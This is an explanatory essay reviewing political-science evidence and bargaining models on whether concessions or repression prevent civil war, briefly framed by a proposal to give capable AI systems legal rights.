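# Does Accommodation or Repression Prevent Rebellion? The Cross-National Evidence and Its Bearing on Bargains with AI Systems

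## The question, the terms and the data

A government that fears a revolt can give its opponents some of what they want, use force against them, or do both. Political scientists have compared what followed these choices in most of the countries that have existed since 1945. They want to know whether concessions or force make an armed rebellion less likely to start, and which settlements keep one from starting again. Mason and Mitchell (2016), in *What Do We Know about Civil Wars?*, estimate that there have been four to five times as many civil wars as wars between states since 1945, so researchers have many cases to compare.

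Some writers on artificial intelligence are now interested in the same comparison. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let highly capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that peaceful trade with humans would be worth more to these systems than conflict. They support this by saying that countries that respect the economic rights of marginalised minorities tend to have less domestic strife.

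### Terms

Accommodation is any concession by a government to challengers, such as a change of policy, a share of government posts, regional autonomy, an amnesty, money or services. Repression is a state's use or threat of physical sanctions against people within its territory to deter or punish opposition. This covers both police beating marchers and an air force bombing villages, and a finding about one may not apply to the other.

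Governments often use accommodation and repression at the same time. Myanmar's army has fought more than thirty armed groups at one time or another. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019), in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, describe how the government offered ceasefires and autonomy deals to all the ethnic groups among them, and the deals that some groups accepted reduced the armed threat from the rest. A policy like that is hard to classify as either one.

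Rebellion is an organised armed challenge to a government. Researchers call it civil war once deaths pass a threshold, which varies by dataset. Riots and violent demonstrations don't count as rebellion, even when people die in them. Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson (2022), in *Violent Political Protest*, put these in a separate category, in which informally organised civilians challenge the state and there are at least 25 casualties in a year. What a government can usefully offer also depends on what the rebels want. Regional autonomy is a plausible offer to rebels who want to secede with part of the country's territory, but not to those who want to replace the government.

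Researchers commonly study three outcomes. Onset is the start of a civil war, duration is how long it lasts, and recurrence is the return of war after one has ended. A policy can do well on one outcome and badly on another. For example, an offer of cabinet seats might end a war early but produce a settlement that collapses two years later.

### How the death threshold changes the list of wars

Most of the studies take their list of conflicts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which compiles it with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). UCDP defines a state-based armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. A conflict counts as a war in any year with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

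Many authors call any conflict above the low threshold of 25 deaths a civil war. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object that the term then covers both a minor insurgency and the war in Syria, which killed more than 400,000 people. A high threshold is also a problem, because a long war can fall below 1,000 deaths for a year or two without anyone having made peace.

Colombia shows how much the coding rule can change the number of wars counted. The UCDP/PRIO list includes fighting there from 1964 through 2013. Only ten of those years reach 1,000 deaths, and they fall into six stretches, the earliest in 1985 and the last in 2004–2005. A researcher who applies the 1,000-death threshold year by year therefore finds six wars and five recurrences, while the lower threshold gives one long conflict. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count two wars, one from 1948 to 1966 and another from 1978 to 2015.

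Whether Mozambique's peace lasted depends on how researchers count deaths. If they require 1,000 deaths a year, the war between the government and the rebel movement RENAMO ended in 1991 and never resumed. If they add up deaths over the whole conflict, the war ended in 1992 and restarted in 2013, when RENAMO took up arms again at a lower level, so the 1992 settlement counts as having failed after 21 years.

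Lists of wars based only on yearly deaths will tend to make outright victory look more stable than it is, because they record a victory only when the fighting stops afterwards. This can distort comparisons between victory and negotiated peace. In Somalia, an Islamist movement took the capital in 2006, and a rival government with Ethiopian backing drove it out that December. By the end of January 2007, the winners faced an insurgency. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl treat this as two victories, neither of which brought peace, whereas a list based only on yearly deaths shows one continuous war and neither victory.

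Researchers also have to decide how many conflicts a country has at one time. UCDP records each pairing of a government with one armed group as a "dyad" and treats a conflict as active when at least one of its dyads reaches 25 deaths. A government fighting four groups in one conflict, with 20 deaths in each dyad, would therefore have no active conflict despite 80 deaths in total. For the second Palestinian uprising, the data show two dyads in 2000 and five in 2001, although few people living through it would have described the increase as three new wars.

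Researchers must also decide how long a quiet period must last before renewed fighting counts as a new war, because UCDP gives two episodes over the same dispute the same identification number however far apart they are. Of the studies that Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl re-examined, one required one quiet year before a new onset and another required two. A third had a stated rule of nine years but seems not to have followed it, since its data include onsets in Mexico in both 1994 and 1996.

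These choices affect the findings. Sambanis (2004), in *What Is Civil War?*, warned that the field had no agreed way to measure civil war and that estimates varied as a result. Fifteen years later he and Schulhofer-Wohl re-ran six published studies with their own list of wars, and the main finding held in two of them. Their list is also open to dispute, because it relies on judgements about when a state's sovereignty has broken down and when it has been restored. But a result that holds across several lists deserves more trust than one that appears on a single list, and results about power-sharing have been among the fragile ones.

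### The other data

The conflict lists record fighting but not what the government conceded beforehand, and they capture repression only at its deadliest. UCDP has a separate category, one-sided violence, for attacks on civilians; WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives the Tanzanian government's crackdown on protests in 2025 as an example. For arrests, torture and lesser violence, researchers use scales such as the Political Terror Scale, which grades states from one to five using human rights reports.

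Two projects supply most of the measures of regime type. Polity gives each country a yearly score from −10, full autocracy, to +10, full democracy, and researchers commonly call the regimes in between, from −5 to +5, anocracies. Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, asks country experts about many separate features of a political system and combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Because it measures these features separately, V-Dem is more useful for testing whether, say, free association matters for rebellion and elections do not.

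Ethnic Power Relations is the main source on inclusion. For each politically relevant ethnic group in each year, its coders judge whether the group's representatives hold executive power alone, share it as senior or junior partners, have none, or face deliberate discrimination by the state. Researchers can use this to test whether a group that lost its place in government last year is more likely to rebel this year. The coders have to judge who actually holds power, because a group can have a cabinet seat that carries no authority.

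Event data are much finer. UCDP defines an event as a use of armed force by an organised actor that kills at least one person at a given place on a given date. Other event datasets, some of them built by software that processes news reports, also include demands, arrests, talks and offers, so researchers can follow a government and its challengers from week to week. The University of Pennsylvania's *Theme 2* describes a project in which Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis used event data to forecast the onset of civil war over shorter periods than yearly data generally allow. The weakness of event data is that news coverage is sparse in remote or censored places, where repression often happens.

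### How common rebellion is

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. *UCDP* (2025) initially reported 61 for 2024. Of the 65 conflicts in 2025, thirteen were wars. Eight were between states, and WKNO reports that in the other 57 a government was fighting rebels inside its own country. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, places the 65 conflicts in 35 countries.

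That figure counts conflicts already under way, some of them decades old, and does not give the chance that a new one breaks out. James Fearon and David Laitin published a commonly used list of new conflicts in 2003, with 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Their data cover about 6,600 country-years (one country observed for one year), so the base rate of onset is a little under 2% per country per year. A lower death threshold raises this rate.

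Recurrence is far more common. Mason and Mitchell cite research in which almost half of the countries that had one civil war relapsed within a few years. If half relapse within five years, the yearly risk is about 13%, and if half relapse within ten, it is about 7%. Either way, a country that has just come out of a war runs several times the risk of an average country, so a policy that cuts the risk by the same proportion in both will prevent more wars in the country that has just had one.

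Few civil wars ended in a peace agreement before 1990. Mason and Mitchell report Joakim Kreutz's count, in which 12 civil wars ended in an agreement and 82 in military victory between 1946 and 1989. Between 1990 and 2005, 27 ended in an agreement and 20 in victory. That makes only 39 agreements in sixty years, most of them after the Cold War, when outside powers had unusual reasons to push for settlements.

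### How to read a result

Studies of peace settlements usually measure how long a settlement survives. If, for example, 8% of the settlements still standing at the start of each year fail during that year, 92% survive the first year, about 85% (0.92²) survive two years, and about 66% (0.92⁵) survive five.

The yearly risk of failure among settlements that have lasted so far is, roughly, the hazard. A hazard ratio compares this risk in two groups, for instance settlements with and without a guaranteed share of the army for former rebels. A ratio of 1 means no difference and a ratio of 0.5 means half the risk at any given time. Halving 8% gives 4%, and survival then looks like this:

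| Years since the settlement | Surviving at 8% failure a year | Surviving at 4% failure a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 96% |
| 5 | 66% | 82% |
| 10 | 43% | 66% |
| 20 | 19% | 44% |

Strictly, a hazard ratio applies to continuous risk, so the share of settlements surviving in one group equals the share surviving in the other raised to the power of the ratio. This gives a five-year survival share of 81% instead of 82% in the safer group. Over a long period, half the hazard leads to more than half as many failures. After twenty years, 81% of the settlements in the riskier group have failed, compared with 56% in the safer one. Real settlements tend to fail early, so a constant yearly rate is a simplification.

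If 39 settlements failed at 8% a year, about 13 would have failed after five years, compared with about 7 at 4% a year. With so few agreements, halving the hazard would mean a difference of only about six cases, and disagreements like the one over Mozambique could remove a good part of that difference.

Studies of onset more often report odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 2% risk is odds of 2 to 98. Many of these studies fit a logistic regression, or logit, whose coefficients give the change in the logarithm of the odds. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio.

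A power-sharing result from Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl illustrates how to read these estimates. Using the 25-death list, Halvard Buhaug, Lars-Erik Cederman and Kristian Gleditsch had found that ethnic power-sharing in the executive had no effect on the onset of civil war, with a coefficient of −0.029. With the other list of wars, the coefficient became 0.501. If these are logit coefficients, the odds ratios are 0.97 and 1.65. The standard errors (0.221 and 0.246) give 95% intervals of about 0.63 to 1.50 and 1.02 to 2.67. The intervals overlap and the second only just excludes no effect, so the evidence that power-sharing is dangerous is weaker than the change in odds ratios suggests. Governments also tend to share power where they already expect trouble, so even a solid association would not show that sharing power causes war.

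Even if the odds ratio of 1.65 were right, a 2% annual risk of war would rise to about 3.3%, or a little over one extra war in a hundred country-years. A 50% risk would rise to 62%. The phrase "raises the odds of war by 65%" describes the relative effect, which for a rare event can sound far more alarming than the absolute one.

A concession that halves a 2% annual risk prevents, on average, one onset in a hundred country-years. In the other 99, the government has made the concession without preventing a war. The difference grows over longer periods. Over twenty years, a country has about a 33% chance of at least one onset if the annual risk is 2%, and about an 18% chance if it is 1%.

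## What models of bargaining predict

A civil war kills people and wrecks farms, roads and towns that the winner would have liked to keep. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from this waste. It is about wars between states, but its argument also applies to a government and rebels. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if the rebels would win with probability p, and war would cost the rebels a and the government b as shares of the prize, both sides prefer any deal that gives the rebels between p − a and p + b to war.

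So neither grievances nor the hope of gain is enough to explain a rebellion, because a deal could have given the rebels as much as they expected from fighting. Something must also have stopped the two sides from finding such a deal or trusting it.

### Private information

One obstacle to a bargain is that each side knows things the other doesn't. Rebels know how many fighters they can call on and how much hardship they would accept, while the government has to guess.

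Suppose the government in the $100 example thinks that the rebels are either tough, so that war is worth $30 to them, or weak, so that it is worth $10. Both types would accept $30, leaving the government with $70. Weak rebels would also accept $10, leaving the government with $90, but tough rebels would fight, and war is worth only $30 to the government. If the government thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the rebels are tough, offering $10 is worth $75 to it on average. That is more than the $70 it would keep by offering $30, so a sensible government would make the low offer and accept a 25% risk of war.

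The government can't learn whether the rebels are tough by asking them, since weak rebels would also claim to be tough. In Fearon's model, statements with no direct consequences for the speaker don't change the risk of war. To convince the government, tough rebels have to do something that weak rebels would avoid, and often that means fighting.

Uncertainty about the other side's strength and resolve explains the start of a war better than its length. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, the two sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

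### The commitment problem

Two sides can fail to reach a settlement even when they know everything about each other. One reason is a commitment problem, in which one side will later gain from breaking the deal and cannot bind itself to keep it. Rebels face this problem when a government asks them to disarm, because the government will have less reason to keep its promises once they do.

A short derivation shows how large a loss of bargaining power rebels can accept. It follows Fearon's set-up but, like Powell, treats the damage from war as a share of the prize. Each period has a prize worth 1, such as a year's public revenue. Both sides value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, so the stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − δ). A war permanently decides who gets the stream and destroys a share κ of it. The rebels win with probability p if they fight now, and with probability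 q if they disarm first and fight later.

If they fight now, they can expect

p(1 − κ)/(1 − δ).

If they settle, the government can give them at most the whole prize in the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it needs to give them only what they could get by fighting in their weakened state. The best deal available is therefore worth

1 + δq(1 − κ)/(1 − δ).

The rebels fight if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition for war:

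(p − δq)(1 − κ) > 1 − δ.

Suppose δ = 0.9, κ = 0.2 and p = 0.5. The whole stream is then worth 10, and fighting now is worth 4 to the rebels. If disarming would cut their chance of winning to q = 0.1, the left side of the condition is 0.328 and the right side is 0.1, so they fight. If q = 0.45, the left side is 0.076 and they settle. When q = 0.1, both sides would still do better with a deal that gave the rebels a permanent 45% share. It would be worth 4.5 to the rebels and 5.5 to the government, while war is worth 4 to each. The deal fails because the government would have no reason to keep giving the rebels 45% once they were too weak to fight for it.

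This version assumes that, after disarmament, the government keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. Powell's more general condition uses the most that the stronger side could credibly hand over, which is everything above what it could get by fighting. In the same notation, no deal can hold if (1 − κ)[p + δ(1 − q)] is greater than 1. The table shows how much the best deal is worth to the rebels under each assumption.

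| Rebels' chance of winning after disarming (q) | Fighting now | Best deal if the government keeps the savings from peace | Best deal if the rebels keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.00 | 1.72 | 3.52 |
| 0.30 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 4.96 |
| 0.45 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 6.04 |

With these numbers, no deal survives if q is below about 0.17, and a deal is possible under either assumption if q is above about 0.42. Between those values, peace depends on how much of the benefit former rebels can keep after they disarm.

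The model does not require either side to be malicious or mistaken about the other's motives. The rebels may know that the government sincerely wants peace, but they fear the peace they would have to accept once they are weaker, as Fearon says of declining states. Patience makes the problem worse, because patient rebels give more weight to the years when they will be weak.

The speed at which rebels lose power matters as well as the amount they lose. Suppose their chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in five equal steps instead of all at once. The government can now keep them from fighting at each step by giving them about 98% of the prize in the first period, falling to 72% in the fifth, and 8% after that. It gives up most of the prize during those five periods but still does better than by going to war. So the model supports slow disarmament, or settlements that let former rebels keep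 some independent strength.

A concession can also cause the problem by making the rebels stronger. Control of a region may bring them taxes, recruits and a defensible border. Powell re-examines a model by Fearon in which one side demands territory piece by piece, and each piece improves its chances in a later war. If every piece changes the odds only slightly, the other side keeps giving way and they never fight. But war can break out over a mountain pass or a river that would change the odds abruptly. A government may therefore refuse to give up a small piece of land but be willing to give up a larger one elsewhere.

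Some prizes, such as a presidency, look impossible to divide. Powell treats this as another commitment problem. If rebels could take the presidency by force 40% of the time, both sides would gain from a lottery that gave the rebels the same 40% chance without the war. But whoever lost the draw could still start fighting.

He also describes how war can start without a shift in power. An army strong enough to deter rebels costs money every year, and a government may decide that one campaign to destroy them would be cheaper. This makes peace that depends on a permanent garrison more fragile.

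### How concessions could bring on a revolt

In the models so far, rebels stay quiet if a deal gives them enough. *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation* (2009) sets out a game of this kind in which both the government and the opposition make choices, unlike in Lichbach's model. The opposition decides whether to protest, the government concedes or represses, and the opposition then escalates or backs down. The opposition doesn't protest against governments strong enough to repress it successfully, and weak governments compromise. Violence escalates only when the model includes a third party that the government wants to look tough to, such as an army that might stage a coup.

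That result depends on the assumption that the opposition cannot win if it escalates after the government has made a credible compromise, because the wider public has got what it wanted and won't join in. There are at least three reasons to doubt this assumption.

#### A concession can reveal weakness

Ginkel and Smith (1999), in *So You Say You Want a Revolution*, model a repressive government, career dissidents and the ordinary people who might join a revolution. In their model, governments rarely offer concessions to protesters. Signalling is one reason, since people who are unsure how strong a government is will look for clues in its actions, including any concessions.

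Suppose onlookers think there is a 30% chance that the government is weak, and that weak governments concede 80% of the time and strong ones 20% of the time. A concession should raise their estimate that the government is weak to about 63% (0.24 out of 0.38), and a refusal should lower it to about 10%. If people join a revolt once they think the government is more likely weak than strong, a concession will set off a revolt. A weak government that foresees this will also refuse, even if the concession itself would have done it little harm.

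The argument applies most strongly to a government with many potential challengers. Fearon notes that a state may fight a damaging war over one dispute so that others don't conclude that it has a lot to lose from fighting. Takagi (2019) raises a similar puzzle about rulers who gave the vote to a selected group. Doing so could require little sacrifice in the short run, but it could also reveal the regime's weakness to potential challengers.

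But a concession is evidence of weakness only if weak governments make it more often than strong ones. If both types conceded equally often in the example, the estimate would stay at 30%. A concession may also be a trap. *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation* describes a 1999 model by Crescenzi in which hardliners sometimes liberalise to draw opponents into the open and then repress them. A lack of repression does not always show goodwill either. In *The Authoritarian Wager*, Slantchev and Matush (2019) find that rulers who can repress all political action do so, while those with moderate capacity may risk allowing it.

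#### Promised reform may not arrive

People may also rebel because they were promised a good concession and didn't get it. Finkel and Gehlbach (2018), in *The Tocqueville Paradox*, model a reform that the central government announces and local elites carry out. These elites often benefit from the existing arrangement, so they deliver less than the government promised. Receiving more than they had before reduces citizens' grievances, but receiving less than they expected adds to them.

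A simplified version shows how the two comparisons can give different results. Let the change in grievance be the shortfall (promise minus delivery) minus the delivery. A modest reform that promises 4 and delivers 3 changes grievance by 1 − 3 = −2. An ambitious one that promises 12 and delivers 5 changes it by 7 − 5 = +2. People receive more from the ambitious reform, but it leaves them angrier than if the government had done nothing. The equal weights on shortfall and delivery are invented, and with less weight on the shortfall, the ambitious reform would also reduce grievance. In Finkel and Gehlbach's model, a more ambitious reform does get larger concessions from local elites when the state is weak, so a reform can raise the risk of rebellion even if it partly succeeds.

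Their main case is Russia's emancipation of the serfs in 1861. In a later book, *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, Finkel and Gehlbach describe the promise of reform as an implicit contract and argue that former serfs rebelled when what they got departed from it. They contrast this with land reform in Bolivia, where a central commission dominated by supporters of the reform largely delivered what the government had promised and so encouraged stability. They conclude that stability depends on who carries out a reform as well as how generous it is.

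But bypassing local elites can also make rebellion more likely. In a related model, Garfias and Sellars assume that rulers depend on these elites to keep order. If state-building sets rulers and elites against each other, peasants expect the elites to do less policing, and a local protest over food becomes more likely to turn into an insurgency. A weak government may therefore have to choose between letting elites dilute its reform and losing their protection.

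#### Moderates may leave extremists in charge

Rebel movements contain people who want different things. In a 2005 model of conciliation and terrorism, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita supposes that moderates accept a government's offer and extremists reject it. The extremists then control what remains of the movement, and violence can increase because they use more of its resources for attacks.

Violence doesn't have to increase when moderates accept a deal, because the movement they leave behind is more extreme but also much smaller. Suppose a movement has 1,000 units of resources and its moderate leaders spend 10% of them, or 100 units, on violence. The moderates then accept a deal and take 800 units with them. Spending on violence rises to 120 units if the extremists devote 60% of the remaining 200 to it, but falls to 80 if they devote 40%.

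Bueno de Mesquita argues that a government may want the deal even if violence rises for a time, because former militants can help it find and defeat those who are still fighting. This also partly solves the commitment problem, because the government still needs the moderates' help after they stop fighting, and they can withhold it if the government breaks its promises. The moderates may therefore have reason to worry about a government that defeats the extremists too quickly.

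### Peace, repression and civil war

The bargaining models are mostly about whether the two sides fight. Besley and Persson's *The Logic of Political Violence* (2011) adds the possibility that only the government uses force. In its model, the group in office and the group out of office each decide how much to spend on armed force. Whichever group ends up in office controls the public revenue and can spend it on public goods or transfer it to the two groups. The group in office pays its soldiers from public funds, whereas the opposition has to draw on its own members' labour.

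The incentive to fight depends on Z, the ratio of the revenue left after spending on public goods to the wage. The larger Z is, the more there is to win relative to the cost of hiring fighters. When Z is below a first threshold, neither side arms and there is peace. Between that threshold and a second, higher one, only the government arms, which is repression. Above the second threshold, both sides arm and there is civil war.

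Political institutions move these thresholds. Let θ be the share of transfers that the rules guarantee to whoever is out of office, from 0 to one half. At one half, both groups get the same whoever governs, so neither gains anything by fighting. For a given effectiveness of armed force, the threshold for repression is proportional to

(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) − γ,

where γ is the chance that power changes hands if neither side arms. If γ is 0.5, raising θ from 0 to 0.25 doubles the value of Z at which repression begins, and raising it to 0.4 multiplies that value by five. In this model, accommodation works when it takes the form of a rule that limits what any future winner can take. The model assumes that the rule holds, however, and making it hold is the problem that sinks deals in Fearon's and Powell's work.

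The order of the three states also depends on the assumption that armed force is useful enough to the government, given its risk of losing office peacefully, for it to arm before the opposition does. Besley and Persson set aside cases where a government leaves an insurgency unopposed, because they think these are rare. They also treat each group as a single actor, which leaves out the split between moderates and extremists.

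They compare the model with data from 1950 to 2005. They count a conflict as a civil war once its cumulative deaths pass 1,000. They count a year as one of repression if it had purges, meaning the jailing or killing of political opponents, but no civil war. This definition of repression misses a great deal of ordinary repression. In the 26 countries with the strongest long-run limits on executive power, 93% of years were peaceful, 3.7% were years of repression and 2.8% were years of civil war. In other countries, the figures were 77%, 8% and 15%.

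Most of those 26 countries are also rich, so the gap can't isolate the effect of limits on power, and Besley and Persson leave a direct test of it to later work. They test whether the same country becomes more violent after a shock. They use natural disasters, which can lower wages and bring in aid, and seats on the United Nations Security Council during the Cold War, which brought in aid. Both raised the chance of repression or civil war, but only in countries with weak limits on executive power. This is better evidence for the model than the raw gap, although it concerns shocks to aid and wages, not concessions to an opposition.

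### Telling the models apart

Several of these models can explain why fighting would follow a government concession, but they make different predictions about who will fight and when.

| Explanation | Who fights | When | What should reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment problem | The group that the government wants to disarm | Before or during disarmament | Slower disarmament, or strength that the group keeps |
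| Signal of weakness | Other groups and onlookers | Soon after the concession, even if the government delivers it | Strong governments that concede as often as weak ones |
| Undelivered reform | The people whom the reform should have helped | After delivery falls short | Officials who support the reform and control its delivery |
| Split between moderates and extremists | Those in the same movement who rejected the deal | Soon after the moderates accept | Help from the moderates against those still fighting |

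Data that record only whether a country had a civil war in a given year can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers need to know which group received the concession, whether the government delivered it, which group fought afterwards and, ideally, in which month. They also need to measure how strong the government was beforehand, since weak governments may be the ones that compromise, as in *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation*.

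Besley and Persson's ordering is a reason to record repression as well as war. In their model, higher wages make peace more likely and civil war less likely, but they can make repression more or less common, because some countries move from repression to peace and others from war to repression. This fits their data, in which purges and civil wars worldwide moved in nearly opposite directions until the early 1990s. A study that counts only civil wars would record a country that went from war to purges as a success.

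## Regime type and the outbreak of civil war

Besley and Persson found far fewer civil wars in countries with strong limits on executive power, but they compared only two groups, and the group without such limits ranges from one-party states that jail their critics to new democracies with disputed elections. Many researchers believe the risk of civil war is highest in countries between full autocracy and full democracy. They call this pattern an inverted U because the risk rises and then falls on a graph running from autocracy to democracy.

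*Democracy and civil war* (Piccone, 2017) describes two major tests of this claim. In 2001, Håvard Hegre, Tanja Ellingsen, Scott Gates and Nils Petter Gleditsch published a study of 152 countries between 1816 and 1992. After allowing for other causes of war, they found few civil wars in harsh autocracies and consistent democracies, and the highest risk in the regimes between them. Fearon and Laitin reached a similar conclusion in 2003 from their list of civil wars between 1945 and 1999. The two teams used different lists of wars, which makes their agreement more convincing. But both measured regimes with Polity data, so a fault in that data could have biased both results.

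### Why a partial opening might be dangerous

A harsh autocracy leaves its opponents little room to organise, and it can buy off some of the people who might lead a revolt. A full democracy lets people organise but also gives them an easier way than fighting to get what they want. An anocracy may let its opponents hold meetings, publish newspapers and recruit members but not change policy or win office, which would give them both an organisation and a reason to fight.

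A simple formula produces the curve. Let x be the openness of a regime, from 0 to 1. Suppose that people's ability to organise equals x, that their unmet demands equal 1 − x, and that the risk of rebellion is proportional to the product, x(1 − x). This product rises from 0.09 when x is 0.1 to 0.25 when x is 0.5, then falls to 0.09 when x is 0.9. If unmet demands fell faster as the regime opened, for instance as (1 − x)², the risk would peak earlier, at one third, and would be lower at every level of openness between 0 and 1. The risk therefore depends on how quickly the government meets people's demands as they become freer to organise.

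Regimes in the middle may also have more rebellions because they are weak. Piccone notes that a state in transition may lack the strength to suppress rebels, who may then see a chance to seize power. If weakness is the cause, a government would gain more from a competent administration and police force than from closing newspapers. Researchers have found it hard to measure regime type separately from state capacity, so they often can't tell these explanations apart.

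### Partial democracies with factionalism

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) divided the regimes between full autocracy and full democracy into several types. They classified regimes using two Polity measures, one of how a country chooses its chief executive and one of how openly people compete for political influence. Their partial autocracies include apartheid South Africa, which held competitive elections but tightly controlled who could take part, and Jordan, which allowed a good deal of participation but no real contest for the top office.

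Partial democracies choose their chief executive in competitive elections, but either the elections aren't fully free and fair or participation isn't fully open. Goldstone and colleagues made a separate category for those with factionalism, in which polarised blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise. They give Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup as examples of factionalism.

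They then took 65 civil wars that began between 1955 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people each, and matched each war with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around that time. They compared conditions two years before each war began. The odds ratios below adjust for infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities.

| Regime two years earlier | Odds of civil war relative to full autocracy | 95% interval |
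|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 7.0 | 2.1 to 23.8 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 2.7 | 0.6 to 12.4 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 28.5 | 6.9 to 118 |
| Full democracy | 1.7 | 0.3 to 10.4 |

Among partial democracies, the odds of civil war were about 11 times higher with factionalism than without it. Partial democracies without factionalism were not clearly more prone to civil war than full autocracies. Their odds of a sudden change, such as a coup against an elected government, were about 13 times those of full autocracies, but this may partly be because autocracies have little democracy to lose.

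The estimate for factionalism is very imprecise. *Civil Society and Civil War Onset* (O'Regan 2018) reused this design, and only about 20 of its 258 country-years were partial democracies with factionalism. If full autocracies had, say, a 0.5% annual risk of civil war, an odds ratio of 28.5 would imply a risk of about 13% for these regimes. The ends of the interval would imply risks of about 3% and 37%.

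### Vreeland's objection

In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, Vreeland (2008) argued that the Polity score already incorporates political violence. Two of its components, which measure how a country regulates political participation and how competitive that participation is, include a factional category. Vreeland quotes Polity's definition of this category, under which competition is "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and extreme cases may involve civil war. The factional codes fall in the middle of both components, so coders may place a country among the anocracies because its people are already fighting.

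An invented example shows how this could create an inverted U even if regime type had no effect on the risk of civil war. Suppose there are 1,000 country-years each of autocracy, mixed regime and democracy. In each group, 100 country-years have serious political violence and a 10% chance of civil war, while the other 900 have a 1% chance. Each group then has 19 wars, or a risk of 1.9%. If coders reclassify every violent year of autocracy or democracy as a mixed regime, mixed regimes have 39 wars in 1,200 country-years, or 3.25%, while autocracies and democracies each have 9 in 900, or 1%. Mixed regimes then look more than three times as dangerous as either.

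Vreeland removed the two components, leaving the parts of the score that describe how a country selects its chief executive and what limits that person's power. With this reduced score, the link between anocracy and civil war disappeared. Vreeland concluded that the original finding reflected an unsurprising connection between political violence and civil war.

His result doesn't show that a partial opening is safe, however. The argument about partial opening depends mainly on how freely people can take part in politics. The components he removed also describe that freedom, so a score without them can't test the argument well.

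Goldstone and colleagues' factional category comes from one of these components, so the objection applies directly to their work. They responded by adding separate measures of political violence and protest to their model. If factionalism were only a proxy for violence, its odds ratio should have dropped sharply, but it did not change significantly. They concluded that the danger comes from polarised relations between political elites in a partly democratic system. This only partly answers the objection, because Polity's coders may have noticed hostility that the separate measures missed, and when scoring a past year they may have known that a war followed it.

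### Results from other measures

V-Dem's separate measures allow a better test. Krishnarajan, Møller and colleagues (2016), in *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War*, used its index of electoral democracy for 1946 to 2010, with a 25-death threshold for conflict. They found the inverted U again after controlling for income, population and time since the last war. They also examined the parts of the index separately. The risk of civil war peaked at intermediate levels of freedom of association and freedom of expression, but it fell as elections became cleaner, except at the very bottom of the scale.

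V-Dem's data also allow a check of Vreeland's objection, because some of its indicators of clean elections record violence and others don't. Of the seven tested, only electoral violence and government intimidation produced an inverted U. The rest, such as vote buying and the accuracy of the voter register, gave flat or falling lines. So violence in the coding can produce the curve, as Vreeland said. But the indices of association and expression also produced the curve, and they contain no indicators of violence.

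That is some of the best evidence for the argument about partial opening, because opponents need these freedoms to organise. It is still only a comparison between countries, with three controls. A state with a weak police force might both enforce its limits on speech patchily and fail to stop rebels, in which case the patchy enforcement would be a symptom of weak policing rather than a cause of rebellion.

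Many tests of the inverted U also assume the shape of the curve in advance. A common method is to add the square of the democracy score, *s*, to a logit:

log odds of onset = a + bs + cs².

If c is negative, the curve peaks at s = −b/(2c). It is an inverted U only if that peak lies well inside the range of actual scores. Other researchers define a middle range of the scale and compare the regimes inside it with the rest, so their results can depend on where they set the cutoffs.

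Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, counted over 100 studies of whether political violence is most common in regimes between autocracy and democracy, and judged the findings inconclusive. They tested the idea with a large set of decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the observations into groups at whatever values best predict violence. Combining the trees gives a curve whose shape the researchers did not choose. They found the most consistent support for this inverted U pattern in minor civil conflict, and no support for the idea that repression is also most common in these regimes.

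Krishnarajan and colleagues also count many minor conflicts because their death threshold is low, so the two results are compatible. A partly open regime may be more likely to face a small rebellion without being much more likely to face a major war. However, Goldstone and colleagues found more major wars in partial autocracies, so the evidence on major wars is mixed.

Cleaner elections may reduce the risk of civil war less than Krishnarajan and colleagues' results suggest. Fjelde, Knutsen and Nygård (2020), in *Which institutions matter?*, also used V-Dem data but separated the limits that the population places on leaders from those that parliaments, courts and rival elites place on them. Both types of limit reduced the risk of civil war, but the reduction was clear only where a country had both. Without a capable parliament or an independent judiciary, freer and fairer elections did not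 make civil war less likely. Krishnarajan and colleagues did not control for parliaments or courts, so their estimate of the effect of clean elections may include some of the effect of these institutions.

Fjelde and colleagues explain their result through the commitment problem. Potential rebels have more reason to believe a leader's promise to share power if a court or parliament can stop the leader from breaking it. On this view, elections without those checks are a weak concession, because the winner can undo earlier commitments.

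### Being in the middle and moving through it

Some countries remain anocracies, between democracy and autocracy, for decades, and others for only a year or two. If anocracies tend not to last, many of their years fall close to a change of regime, and the change may be what raises the risk of civil war. Suppose every type of regime has a 4% annual risk of civil war within five years of a change and a 1.5% risk at other times. If half of all years under anocracy fall within five years of a change, but only a tenth of years under other regimes do, the average annual risk is 2.75% for anocracies and 1.75% for the rest, even though the type of regime itself has no effect.

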